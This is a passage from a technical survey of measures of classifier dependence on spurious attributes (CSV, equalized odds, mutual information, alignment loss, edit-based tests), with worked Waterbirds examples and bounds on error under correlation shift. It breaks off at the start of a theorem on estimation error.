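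*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing models when the sources of their data change, shows that the risk of a model with separation still depends on how common the classes are, as well as on its performance within each class. Yi and colleagues construct a case in which the risk of every classifier depends on the class frequencies. Their loss is 4 or 6 in one class and 1 or 3 in the other, depending on the classifier's answer. The expected loss is always at least 1 higher in the first class, so the risk changes by at least as much as the frequency of that class. They chose the loss to produce this result. If the loss instead counts errors, a classifier that is equally accurate in both classes has the same error rate whatever their frequencies.

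To deal with such changes, Yi and colleagues multiply the training loss by a weight w(y) for each class. For a model that satisfies separation, they prove that

| E_P[w(Y) loss(f(X), Y)] − R(Q, f) | ≤ 2M · TV

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the reweighted class frequencies and those in the test data. If the test frequencies are known, the weights Q(y)/P(y) make both sides zero. If they are unknown, Yi and colleagues recommend giving all classes equal total weight, which minimizes the largest possible distance, reducing it to (K − 1)/K for K classes.

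For two classes, the bound is then M, which is no help because both risks already lie between 0 and M. But the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The differences in class frequencies sum to zero, so subtracting M/2 from every loss leaves the left side unchanged and halves the right side. The balanced error rate of a two-class model with separation can therefore differ from its test error rate by at most 0.5. A developer who has measured the error rate in each class can use the higher one as an upper limit.

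A change in class frequencies can also change which classifier is best. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) argues this for sentiment classification, where an author's opinion produces the words of a review. Even if the distribution of words given the opinion stays fixed, the probability of an opinion given the words also depends on how common each opinion is, by Bayes' theorem. For example, if a phrase is three times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, a review that contains it is positive with probability 0.75 when the classes are equally common, but 0.25 when only a tenth of reviews are positive. A training method that requires one predictor to be best in every environment may therefore stop the model from adapting to the change in class frequencies.

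### Groups absent from training

If the training set contained no waterbirds on land, their error rate r could be anything from 0 to 1, because two populations could produce exactly the same training data and differ completely in how the classifier performs on that group. With the other three error rates unchanged, the exact worst case would be

0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × max(0.05, r)

which lies between 0.13 and 0.605. Measured only on the groups present, the waterbirds would have no gap at all, since they would all be on water. CSV would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 because the data had become less informative, and someone who took this figure at face value would conclude that the classifier was safer.

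A known upper limit on the size of the missing group tightens the bound. If at most a tenth of waterbirds will appear on land, the classifier's error rate on waterbirds is at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. Combined with the worst case for landbirds, this limits the overall error to 0.1775.

Yi and colleagues call overlap a mild condition because it requires no minimum number of examples in each group, and they suggest that generative models could synthesize missing examples. However, a loss measured on synthetic photographs of waterbirds on land applies to real ones only if the generator reproduces the real distribution, and the training data are not enough to confirm that it does.

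Missing groups also make it harder to learn a good classifier. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The images and numerical labels would be exactly the same if the task were to name the background instead of the bird, so the data provide no basis for favouring the bird over the background.

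The table gives worst-group accuracy for several methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, where 95% of training birds have their usual background, and on a version where all of them do. In the second version, two of the four groups are absent from training but still occur in the test set.

| Method | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
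| DFR, which retrains the last layer of a network | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER, the method of Liu and colleagues | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary training on the bird alone | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Group DRO and DFR, which both use group labels, do very well as long as a few birds appear on their unusual backgrounds. Without those birds, they lose most of their advantage over ordinary training, and DFR ends up less than two percentage points ahead. The last row of the table is for models trained and tested on only the part of the image with the bird. Their accuracy hardly changes, so the birds remain recognizable in the 100% version, and the backgrounds cause most of the other models' loss of accuracy.

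SupER beats the best competing method by 17.6 points in worst-group accuracy because it brings in information from outside the training set. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to find the parts of an image that match a broader category such as "bird", and trains the classifier to rely on those parts. This is good evidence that knowing what the labels refer to can make up for missing groups. But Liu and colleagues could measure accuracy on the missing groups only because their test set contained them, so this result does not restore the bound.

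### Causes of the correlation

Whether a real change leaves the inputs within each group alone depends on how the data come about. The chest X-ray model of Makar and D'Amour is anti-causal, which means that the label helps to cause the input. Pneumonia and sex do not cause each other but correlate because of some third factor, such as where the data come from. The features through which pneumonia affects the image, which some unknown function can recover exactly, form a sufficient statistic, X*. With Z for sex, every test distribution then has the form

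Q(X, X*, Y, Z) = P(X | X*, Z) P(X* | Y) P(Y) Q(Z | Y)

Only the last factor can differ from training. The first two determine P(X | Y, Z), so the distribution of X-rays within each group stays fixed.

Separation gives constant risk because it makes the group risks within each class equal, so the attribute's frequency does not matter. The proof uses the causal model only to establish that the group risks and class frequencies stay fixed. It does not use the assumption that X* is recoverable.

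That assumption matters for a different result, that the best predictor with constant risk is E[Y | X*], the probability of pneumonia given the relevant features. A model can compute this probability because X* is recoverable from the image. When pneumonia and sex are unrelated, the rest of the image gives no further information about pneumonia, so this prediction is the best possible. It also has the same risk on every distribution in the family. Another predictor with constant risk therefore cannot do better, because it would have to beat this one even when pneumonia and sex are unrelated. If the signs of a disease differ with the attribute, as with children's and adults' electrocardiograms, this description of the best predictor no longer applies. The proof of constant risk still holds as long as P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed.

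The bound from CSV likewise holds for any two distributions that satisfy its conditions, whatever caused them. Causal knowledge helps in judging whether data from another hospital will satisfy those conditions.

The conditions for the bound often fail when the input causes the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a model that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will mark it as helpful. The attribute is whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose that half of all reviews are well written, book and clothing reviews are equally common, and readers of book reviews are more likely to mark a review as helpful. Suppose also that in the training data, all book reviews happen to be positive and all clothing reviews negative.

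| Reviews | Chance that readers find a well-written review helpful | Chance for a badly written review |
|---|---|---|
| Books, all positive | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clothing, all negative | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review is well written does not use sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But it violates separation, because among the reviews that readers did find helpful, two-thirds of the positive ones are well written, compared with three-quarters of the negative ones. The gap is one-twelfth in each class, so the model's CSV is about 0.083. To satisfy separation, the model would have to use sentiment or discard information about the writing.

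P(X | Y, Z) is not fixed here either. If books started to attract negative reviews, the share of well-written texts among helpful negative reviews would fall from three-quarters towards two-thirds. The relation between writing and helpfulness also depends on the mix of products. A well-written review is helpful with probability 0.7 in the training data, but this would rise to 0.8 if all the reviews were of books. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes the general problem that predictions from the observed causes of an outcome can become unreliable when the unobserved causes change.

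The bound is more likely to hold when the correlation comes from selection. Suppose a website includes each example in its data with a probability that depends only on the label and the attribute. Selection then changes how common each group is but not the distribution of inputs within it, P(X | Y, Z), whether labels cause inputs or inputs cause labels. The bound still requires fixed class frequencies, which selection may change.

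### Choosing the right independence condition

Veitch and colleagues want a model to be counterfactually invariant, which means that its prediction for each input would have been the same if the attribute had been different:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) is the same for every z, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with attribute value z. Ordinary data contains only one version of each input, so this property can't be checked directly, but it has consequences that can be tested. When the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant model provably satisfies separation, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. When the input causes the label and the correlation comes from a common cause of label and attribute, such as the type of product, the model instead satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z. When the input causes the label but the correlation comes from selection,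 the model satisfies separation again, provided that the association is purely spurious. This requirement rules out cases such as enthusiasm leading reviewers to write longer reviews that really are more helpful.

Kaur and colleagues extend the analysis to several attributes at once. In their causal graph, some unobserved features of the input cause the label, and the attribute affects the input without causing the label. The independence conditions those features satisfy depend on how the attribute and label are related.

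| Relation between attribute and label | Independent of the attribute overall? | Independent within each class? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Yes | Yes |
| The label causes the attribute | Not in general | Yes |
| A common cause affects both | Yes | Not in general |
| Selection on both | Not in general | Yes |

Neither condition is valid in every row. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition on the features, attributes and label is, so a training method that always imposes the same one must fail on some data set. This is consistent with the theorem of Yi and colleagues that separation gives constant risk, because that theorem assumes P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed, whereas a common cause can change it, as in the review example.

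Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support the theory. They trained language models on Amazon reviews and penalized differences in output between attribute values, either overall or within each class. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed, but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set. They also ran tests on MultiNLI, where annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. The within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy there, while the overall penalty did no better than ordinary training.

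Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of toys whose lighting was correlated with the type of toy. Accuracy was 72.7% when they imposed independence from the lighting overall, 79.7% when they imposed it within each class, and 85.4% when they imposed it within each class and environment. The environments contained different toys, so comparisons across environments reflected real differences between the objects as well as differences in lighting.

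Veitch and colleagues warn that these conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. One reason is that the conditions concern distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns individual inputs. Suppose a model gives gulls a score of 0.9 on water and 0.6 on land, gives ducks the opposite scores, and sees equal numbers of both on each background. Waterbirds then have the same distribution of scores on water and on land, but changing the background would change every bird's score. The bound still holds, because it requires only equal average losses. The dependence on background becomes a problem if the species mix changes, for instance if all the waterbirds on land are gulls.

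The other reason is that a model's output can be statistically independent of an attribute that still influences it. This can happen if some attribute values never appear in training or if the causal graph leaves out a common cause of the attribute and the input. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the same independence conditions without requiring the attribute to be discrete, and examines whether independence indicates anything about how close a model is to counterfactual invariance.

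Choosing the right condition can require knowing how the data were generated. A developer can check from the data whether an attribute is correlated with the label and, under special assumptions, work out why. But Kaur and colleagues show that when the causal features also vary between environments, the developer cannot tell from observed data whether the label causes the attribute, the two share a cause, or selection has made them correlated.

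## Other ways to measure dependence on an attribute

Some measures of a classifier's dependence on an attribute compare its outputs for different groups, as CSV does. Others examine its representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input and that its final layer turns into class scores. Researchers can also change the attribute in the input and record how the output changes. These methods can give conflicting results for the same classifier, and only some of them bound its error after a correlation shift.

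### Gaps between groups

A simple output measure is the worst-group risk minus the average risk. For the invented bird classifier, this gap is 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405. The error can rise by at most this much under any mixture of the four groups, even if the class frequencies change too. But like the worst-group risk, the gap can be high just because the classifier is bad at one class. For example, a program that labels every bird a landbird has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

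Comparing each class's worst group with the average for that class solves this problem. The difference is 0.21 − 0.02 = 0.19 for landbirds and 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38 for waterbirds, with a mean of 0.285. This is exactly the distance from the training error of 0.045 to the worst possible error of 0.33 under a correlation shift. In general,

max over Q of R(Q, f) − R(P, f) = Σ_y P(y) [ max_z r(y, z) − r̄(y) ]

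where r̄(y) is the average loss in class y, as before. Any upper limit on the within-class difference is therefore also a limit on how much a correlation shift can raise the risk.

Fairness researchers use a closely related measure called the equalized-odds difference. A two-class classifier satisfies equalized odds if, among examples with the same correct label, it gives a positive answer equally often for every attribute value. This condition is separation applied to the final decision. The equalized-odds difference is the largest gap in the rate of positive answers between attribute values within either class. For the invented classifier, the gaps are 0.40 for waterbirds and 0.20 for landbirds, so the difference is 0.40.

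With two classes and a loss that counts errors, CSV is an average of these departures. The equalized-odds difference is therefore at least as large as CSV, and it gives a valid but looser bound on the test error, 0.045 + 0.40 = 0.445 instead of 0.345. Some researchers report the mean of the two departures, which equals CSV when the classes are equally common. Others report only the equal-opportunity difference, which is the departure among positive examples. It can be zero even when the classifier treats negative examples very differently on land and on water, so it does not bound the overall error.

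### Information about the attribute in the representation

Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, argue that measures based on a model's outputs can miss bias in its representation. They trained a network to recognize hair color in CelebA, then froze its features and retrained only the final layer, with resampling to reduce the class imbalance. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and mean accuracy over groups by 8, although the features had not changed.

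They therefore propose to measure the mutual information between the features F and the attribute Z, given the label:

I(F; Z | Y) = E_Y [ KL( P(F, Z | Y) ‖ P(F | Y) P(Z | Y) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the joint distribution of features and attribute within a class with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The measure is zero exactly when the features and attribute are independent within every class. When it is zero, any final layer on top of the features satisfies separation, so its risk stays constant under every correlation shift.

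A positive value also gives a bound. Write I_y for the mutual information within class y. It is an average, over attribute values, of the divergence between one group's features and those of the whole class:

I_y = Σ_z P(z | y) KL( P(F | y, z) ‖ P(F | y) )

No term in this sum is negative, so the divergence for a single group is at most I_y / P(z | y). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on the difference in expected loss. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then

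r(y, z) − r̄(y) ≤ M √( I_y / (2 P(z | y)) )

This limit is weak for rare groups. If 5% of waterbirds are on land and I_y is only 0.01 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the error rate on that 5% could still exceed the average for all waterbirds by up to √0.1, or about 0.32.

Mutual information also depends on how common the attribute values are. For the invented classifier, the mutual information between the decision and the background, given the class, is about 0.025 nats. It would be 0.090 nats if half of each class were on each background and the four error rates stayed the same. CSV is 0.30 in both cases. A developer therefore can't use mutual information to compare models across data sets whose correlations differ in strength.

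The measure is also difficult to estimate. Seo and colleagues compute it as I(F; Z, Y) − I(F; Y) and train neural networks to estimate the two terms. Each network gives a lower bound on its term, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. The estimate may therefore violate the limit above, which holds for the true mutual information.

Their CelebA experiments, with gender as the attribute, show how far the measures can diverge.

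| Task and training method | Mutual information | Equal-opportunity difference | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color, ordinary training | 0.435 | 0.48 | 53.2% |
| Hair color, group DRO | 0.409 | 0.17 | 77.6% |
| Hair color, group DRO with a mutual-information penalty | 0.045 | 0.09 | 85.4% |
| Smiling, ordinary training | 0.126 | 0.01 | 88.6% |
| Smiling, ordinary training with the penalty | 0.011 | 0.08 | 89.0% |

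On hair color, group DRO removed almost two-thirds of the equal-opportunity difference but hardly changed the information about gender in the features. On smiling, the penalty removed more than 90% of that information, yet the equal-opportunity difference rose from 0.01 to 0.08. The output measures are more relevant for judging the error of one finished classifier, while the information in the features matters more for reusing the features on another task or retraining the final layer.

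### Kernels and variances

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) detects dependence by comparing pairs of examples. It uses a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two items are. For N examples, let K be the matrix of similarities between their features and L the matrix of similarities between their attribute values. Then

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is high if examples with similar features also tend to have similar attribute values. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. A test for separation has to compute it within each class. A small positive value limits the difference in loss between groups only if the loss varies smoothly enough with the features, in a sense that depends on the kernel. This condition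 is hard to check for a trained network.

Conditional variance penalties are simpler. They measure how much a model's output or loss varies among examples that it should treat alike, such as photographs of the same bird on different backgrounds. One version uses the variance of the group losses within a class:

V_y = Σ_z P(z | y) [ r(y, z) − r̄(y) ]²

With two groups that make up shares p and 1 − p of the class, V_y equals p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their losses. For the invented classifier, this is 0.0019 for landbirds and 0.0076 for waterbirds. These values are small because few birds have the unusual background, but dividing them by 0.05 × 0.95 and taking square roots recovers the gaps of 0.20 and 0.40. With more groups, no group's loss can differ from the class average by more than √(V_y / P(z | y)). Like mutual information, this variance can be used to bound the error after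 a shift, but the bound is loose when a group is rare. Using the variance of outputs instead of losses requires a further assumption about how the loss depends on the output.

### The alignment loss and its bound

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measure how far apart a network places examples that have the same label but different attribute values. If h(x) is the representation of input x, and g and g′ are two groups in the same class, then

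L_align(g, g′) = the average of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ over all x in g and x′ in g′

For waterbirds, this means pairing every training photograph on land with every one on water and averaging the distances between their representations. The alignment loss of a class, L_align(y), is the largest such average among its pairs of groups.

Their main theorem assumes that the final layer is linear and that its weight matrix has a norm of at most B. The loss must lie between 0 and C₂, and it must change by at most C₁ times any change in the network's output. If class y has k groups and group g has n_g training examples, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

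max_z r(y, z) − r̄(y) ≤ B C₁ L_align(y) + max_g C₂ √( 8 ln(k/δ) / n_g )

The left side is the expected loss in the class's worst group minus the class average. The proof begins with two groups. If two representations are a distance D apart, the final layer's outputs differ by at most BD and the losses by at most B C₁ D. The average losses in the two samples therefore differ by at most B C₁ times the average distance. The second term accounts for the gap between average losses in a sample and expected losses in the population. The class average is a weighted average of group losses, so if no two groups' losses differ by more than the right side, the worst group's loss cannot exceed the class average by more than that either.

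This result also limits OOD error, though Zhang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The class-weighted average of the left side equals the largest possible rise in risk under a correlation shift, so the same average of the right side is an upper bound on that rise. The proof also bounds the difference between every two groups in a class, so the same quantity is an upper bound on CSV.

However, the proof assumes the network is fixed before the sample is drawn, whereas the theorem uses the training examples, which the network has already adapted to. A large network can place its training examples close together and have almost no loss on any of them, yet still make many more mistakes on new waterbirds on land than on new waterbirds on water. The argument works if the developer computes the alignment loss on held-out data, but on training data it needs an additional term for overfitting.

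The bound can also be very loose. With two groups, a largest loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.73 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,950 examples in the smallest group. The alignment loss is zero only if all the examples in a class have the same representation, so two groups with identical, spread-out distributions have a positive alignment loss but no gap in loss. The alignment loss also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all features by ten and multiplying the final weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the alignment loss by 90%, so only its product with B is comparable between models.

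Zhang and colleagues used Waterbirds to compare several versions of contrastive training, which pulls the representations of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. They used an ordinary model's predictions as a stand-in for the background. The first two numerical columns are in units of 0.1.

| Choice of examples to push apart | Alignment loss | Information about the background | Worst-group accuracy |
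|---|---|---|---|
| Different class, same prediction by the ordinary model | 6.02 | 0.02 | 88.5% |
| Different class | 6.22 | 1.60 | 82.2% |
| Same prediction by the ordinary model | 6.67 | 0.16 | 86.1% |
| Different class, with pairs to pull together also chosen by class alone | 6.93 | 4.84 | 62.3% |

The alignment loss ranks the best and worst versions correctly but reverses the middle two. The information about the background ranks all four correctly here. On CelebA, neither measure ranks all four correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried minimizing the alignment loss directly. This cut it by about two-thirds on Waterbirds, but the reported average accuracy of 82.3% is below the worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. An average over groups cannot be lower than the lowest group's accuracy, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

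### Do earlier measures control OOD error?

Yi and colleagues write that several earlier measures are connected to OOD error but don't directly control it. They object that these measures are based on the wrong kind of invariance. One kind requires the joint distribution of outputs and labels to be the same for every attribute value, which is impossible if the label and attribute are correlated. For example, waterbirds would have to be equally common on land and on water.

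The other kind requires only that the outputs have the same distribution for every attribute value. Suppose 95% of each class has its usual background, and a classifier must label half of the photographs on each background "waterbird". Only 5% of the birds on land are waterbirds, so even a classifier that labels all of those correctly must mislabel 45% of the photographs on land, all of them landbirds. On water, it must mislabel the same share, all of them waterbirds. The error rate is then 0.47 for birds on their usual background and 0 for the others, so CSV is 0.47 even though the outputs are independent of the background.

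The objection is therefore sound for measures that ignore the label, but it does not cover all the measures Yi and colleagues name. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that some earlier methods already aimed for independence within each class. The alignment loss, which Zhang and colleagues published a few months earlier, also gives a bound when the developer computes it on held-out data. So do the equalized-odds difference for error rates and conditional mutual information for bounded losses. CSV differs in that its bound needs no constant for the network's weights and does not get looser when a group is rare. It is also the exact width of the range of possible risks.

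### Changing the attribute in the input

All the measures so far compare different examples, which may differ in ways that nobody recorded. An edit-based test compares two versions of the same example. If an edit removes only one attribute and the model's output changes, the model must depend on that attribute.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such tests for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The system removes duplicates and faulty programs, then keeps only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.

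For each pattern, another language model edits texts to remove it while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks the label. The test then measures the average change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as verified if the average drop exceeds a set threshold and is statistically significant.

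Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained on MNLI. They verified 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, and got the same results in three training runs. Removing an overlap of more than two words between the sentences lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 percentage points, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, so two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

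One pattern failed for both models despite having the strongest association with a label. In these pairs, the first sentence contains a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never", which multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and its average change of 7.4 points is close to the one for negation, so the test may have had too few examples.

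Movie reviews served as a control. In each of two data sets, the system found ten words or phrases associated with positive or negative reviews. Five from one set and eight from the other occurred often enough to test. None had a significant effect, and the average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 percentage points, so the test doesn't flag every strong correlation. Words such as "terrible" express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect, and an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it another way.

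On CivilComments, all ten patterns had an effect. For BERT, removing religious keywords lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, and removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8. But an insult is often part of what makes a comment toxic, so the larger drop does not necessarily indicate a worse shortcut. If a comment contained several patterns, the edits removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava note that the measured change is an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

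The test can find shortcuts that nobody has labeled in advance, but the average change in probability does not bound OOD error. To estimate the gap between waterbirds on water and on land, the developer would need edited photographs that follow the distribution of real photographs in the other group, and would have to record the change in loss within the class. Opposite effects on individual examples can also cancel in the average, as with the gulls and ducks described earlier, but the average absolute change would reveal the dependence.

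Photographs built from separate parts allow cleaner edits. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replace the background in Waterbirds images while keeping the bird fixed. They measure how much the predicted class's score falls when they remove a cue. Then, as the network processes the original image, they replace the values at the cue's location with those from the edited image, one layer at a time. This undoes most of the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence has spread to other locations. Examining only the background's locations in a late layer could therefore lead someone to underestimate how much the classifier depends on the background.

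### Agents that follow a planted cue

The same kind of test works for decisions other than the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, a language model that can search the web or run Python code while it solves a problem. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which Python is useful.

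In each run, the researchers added a cue to all the questions of one kind. The cue might be a tag that looked like a reference to a web index but gave no information about whether a search was necessary. They then gave the agent new math problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | Increase in searches, harder mathematics | Increase in searches, school mathematics |
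|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Reference tag | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

Without training on the cue, the increases never exceeded 1.8 points. The largest effect was a rise in the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, yet accuracy on the same problems was only 1.4 points lower with the cue. The agent could search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A measure based only on the loss of the final answer, such as CSV, would miss most of this dependence.

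Adding programming cues to the mathematical problems had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the agent had learned, since its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. When they swapped the cues, programming cues on factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. They conclude that a shortcut forms only after the agent has learned to use the tool well, and that the effect is stronger if the cue's meaning fits the tool.

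They also varied how reliably the formatting instruction accompanied factual questions. On the harder mathematics, searches increased by 21.7 points at 100%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. This looks like a threshold, but each condition had only one training run of one model. The comparison between a well-learned tool and a badly learned one also rests on only two kinds of task. The web-index effect is so large that it is hard to explain by chance, but the threshold and the role of competence with the tool are much less certain.

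### A covariance for regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study models that predict a number. They divide each input into a core part c, which determines the label g apart from random noise, and a spurious part s, which is only correlated with c. For a photograph of a boat, c would be the boat and s the blue background. They replace c with an independently drawn core part c̃, such as a truck, and measure

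C = Cov( f(c̃, s), g )

The model receives a truck on the boat's background, and C measures whether its output still varies with the original label, "boat". Since c̃ is unrelated to g, any covariance must come through the background.

If the outputs and the labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on data with independent core and spurious parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or about 0.27 for C = 0.5. Because this is a lower bound, unlike the upper bound from CSV, a large C guarantees a large error on such data, but the error may still be large when C is small.

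For linear regression, the theory predicts how C changes with regularization, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. A simple case shows the pattern. Suppose that c and s are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation α, that the label equals c, and that data are unlimited. Then

C = α² λ / ( (1 + λ)² − α² )

With α = 0.9, C is 0 without regularization because the model puts all its weight on c. C rises to 0.20 at λ = 0.1 and peaks at about 0.28 near λ = 0.44. At these moderate strengths, the model starts to use s because dividing the weight between two correlated inputs reduces the penalty. C falls to 0.07 at λ = 10, but only because such a strong penalty shrinks all the outputs towards zero.

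With limited, noisy data, some regularization improves predictions on the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and under a condition on the core part, the λ that minimizes error on that distribution lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. A developer who chooses λ using ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that depends on the spurious part. Bombari and Mondelli also find that C tends to be larger when the spurious part is simple, meaning that it varies mostly in a few directions, as plain backgrounds do.

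To study large models, they use random features, a type of network in which only the final layer learns. If such a network has far more parameters than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with an effective penalty of

λ_eff = a · 2d/n + b · 2dλ/p

where 2d is the number of input values, n the number of examples and p the number of parameters. The constants a and b depend on the network's nonlinear activation function. The first term remains when λ is zero, so a very large network can depend on the spurious part even without explicit regularization. This agrees with their experiments on two-layer networks trained on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. The theory does not predict that dependence always grows with size. Once a network is large enough for the formula to apply, adding parameters shrinks only the second term and leaves the first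 unchanged.

### Dependence that the final layer does not use

In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested how well dependence in the representation predicts a loss of accuracy. They generated points in a plane from two binary attributes, A and B. They set B at random in 400 of the 40,000 training examples, and B was equal to A in the rest. A network learned one representation for predicting A and another for predicting B. B was easier to recognize, so the network could use it as a shortcut to A.

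With ordinary training, accuracy in predicting A fell from 99.97% on data where B equaled A to 58.56% on data where B was random. The dependence between the two representations, measured by normalized HSIC on the random data, was 0.786. When Sreekumar and Boddeti gave the rare random examples as much weight as the others, accuracy fell less, from 93.24% to 68.65%, and the dependence was 0.537.

They then trained many networks of different sizes with this equal weighting. The rank correlation between dependence and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every network with a large drop had high dependence, but some networks with high dependence had little or no drop.

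The reason is that a representation can contain information that the final layer does not use. In the linear version of their model, the input has one part X_A that reflects A and another part X_B that reflects B. The representation is θ_A X_A + θ_B X_B, where θ_A and θ_B are vectors, and the final layer multiplies it by a vector of weights w:

prediction = (w · θ_A) X_A + (w · θ_B) X_B

When B is independent of A, the second term adds (w · θ_B)² E[X_B²] to the expected squared error. Sreekumar and Boddeti state that this is above zero whenever θ_B is, but w · θ_B must also be nonzero, because the final weights can cancel the contribution of B. For example, if one feature is "shape plus background" and another is "background", both features depend on the background, but a final layer that subtracts the second from the first uses only the shape for its prediction.

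This also explains how Seo and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy by 19 points without changing any features. Their new final layer used the same information differently. Conversely, retraining the final layer on data where the attribute and the class are strongly correlated may bring an unused attribute back into the predictions. No final layer can do this if the features are independent of the attribute within each class. High dependence in the representation is therefore a reason to test the outputs, but not enough to predict a large error.

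| Measure | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | Losses, labels and attributes | Limits the change in risk under any correlation shift |
| Worst-group risk minus average risk | Losses, labels and attributes | Limits the rise in risk under any mixture of the groups |
| Equalized-odds difference | Two-class decisions, labels and attributes | Limits the change in error rate under any correlation shift |
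| Conditional mutual information | Features, labels, attributes and an estimator | Limits the rise in a bounded loss, but weakly for rare groups |
| HSIC within each class | Features, labels, attributes and a kernel | Constant risk if the true value is zero; otherwise needs a smooth loss |
| Variance of group losses within a class | Losses, labels, attributes and group frequencies | Gives the gap exactly for two groups; weak for rare groups otherwise |
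| Alignment loss | Held-out features, labels and attributes, and the size of the final weights | Limits the within-class gap for a smooth, bounded loss, plus a sampling term |
| Edit-based tests | A way to change the attribute alone, and the model's outputs | Shows an effect on the edited examples; no bound on OOD error without further assumptions |
| Covariance of Bombari and Mondelli | Labels, and inputs with separable core and spurious parts | Sets a minimum squared error when the two parts are independent |

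## Estimating the gap when the attribute is recorded

The definition of CSV uses expected losses, which nobody can observe directly. A developer who has recorded the background of each photograph can estimate them by averaging the loss over the examples in each group. Yi and colleagues put these averages into the definition. Let L̂(k, z) be the average loss over the n_kz examples with label k and attribute value z, let n_k be the number of examples in class k, and let n be the number in the whole sample. Then

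CSV_est(f) = Σ_k (n_k / n) [ max_z L̂(k, z) − min_z L̂(k, z) ]

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. It needs at least one example from every group, which is the overlap condition again.

Suppose the developer of the invented bird classifier counts its mistakes on 1,000 held-out photographs and gets the following results.

| Group | Photographs | Mistakes | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
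| Landbirds on land | 475 | 5 | 0.011 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 5 | 0.200 |
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 24 | 0.051 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 11 | 0.440 |

The estimated gaps are 0.19 and 0.39, so the estimate of CSV is 0.29. This is within 0.01 of the true value, 0.30, but one more mistake on a waterbird on land would have raised that group's error rate by 0.04 and the estimate by 0.02.

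### How fast the error shrinks

Theorem 4 of Yi and colleagues limits how far the estimate can fall below the true value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

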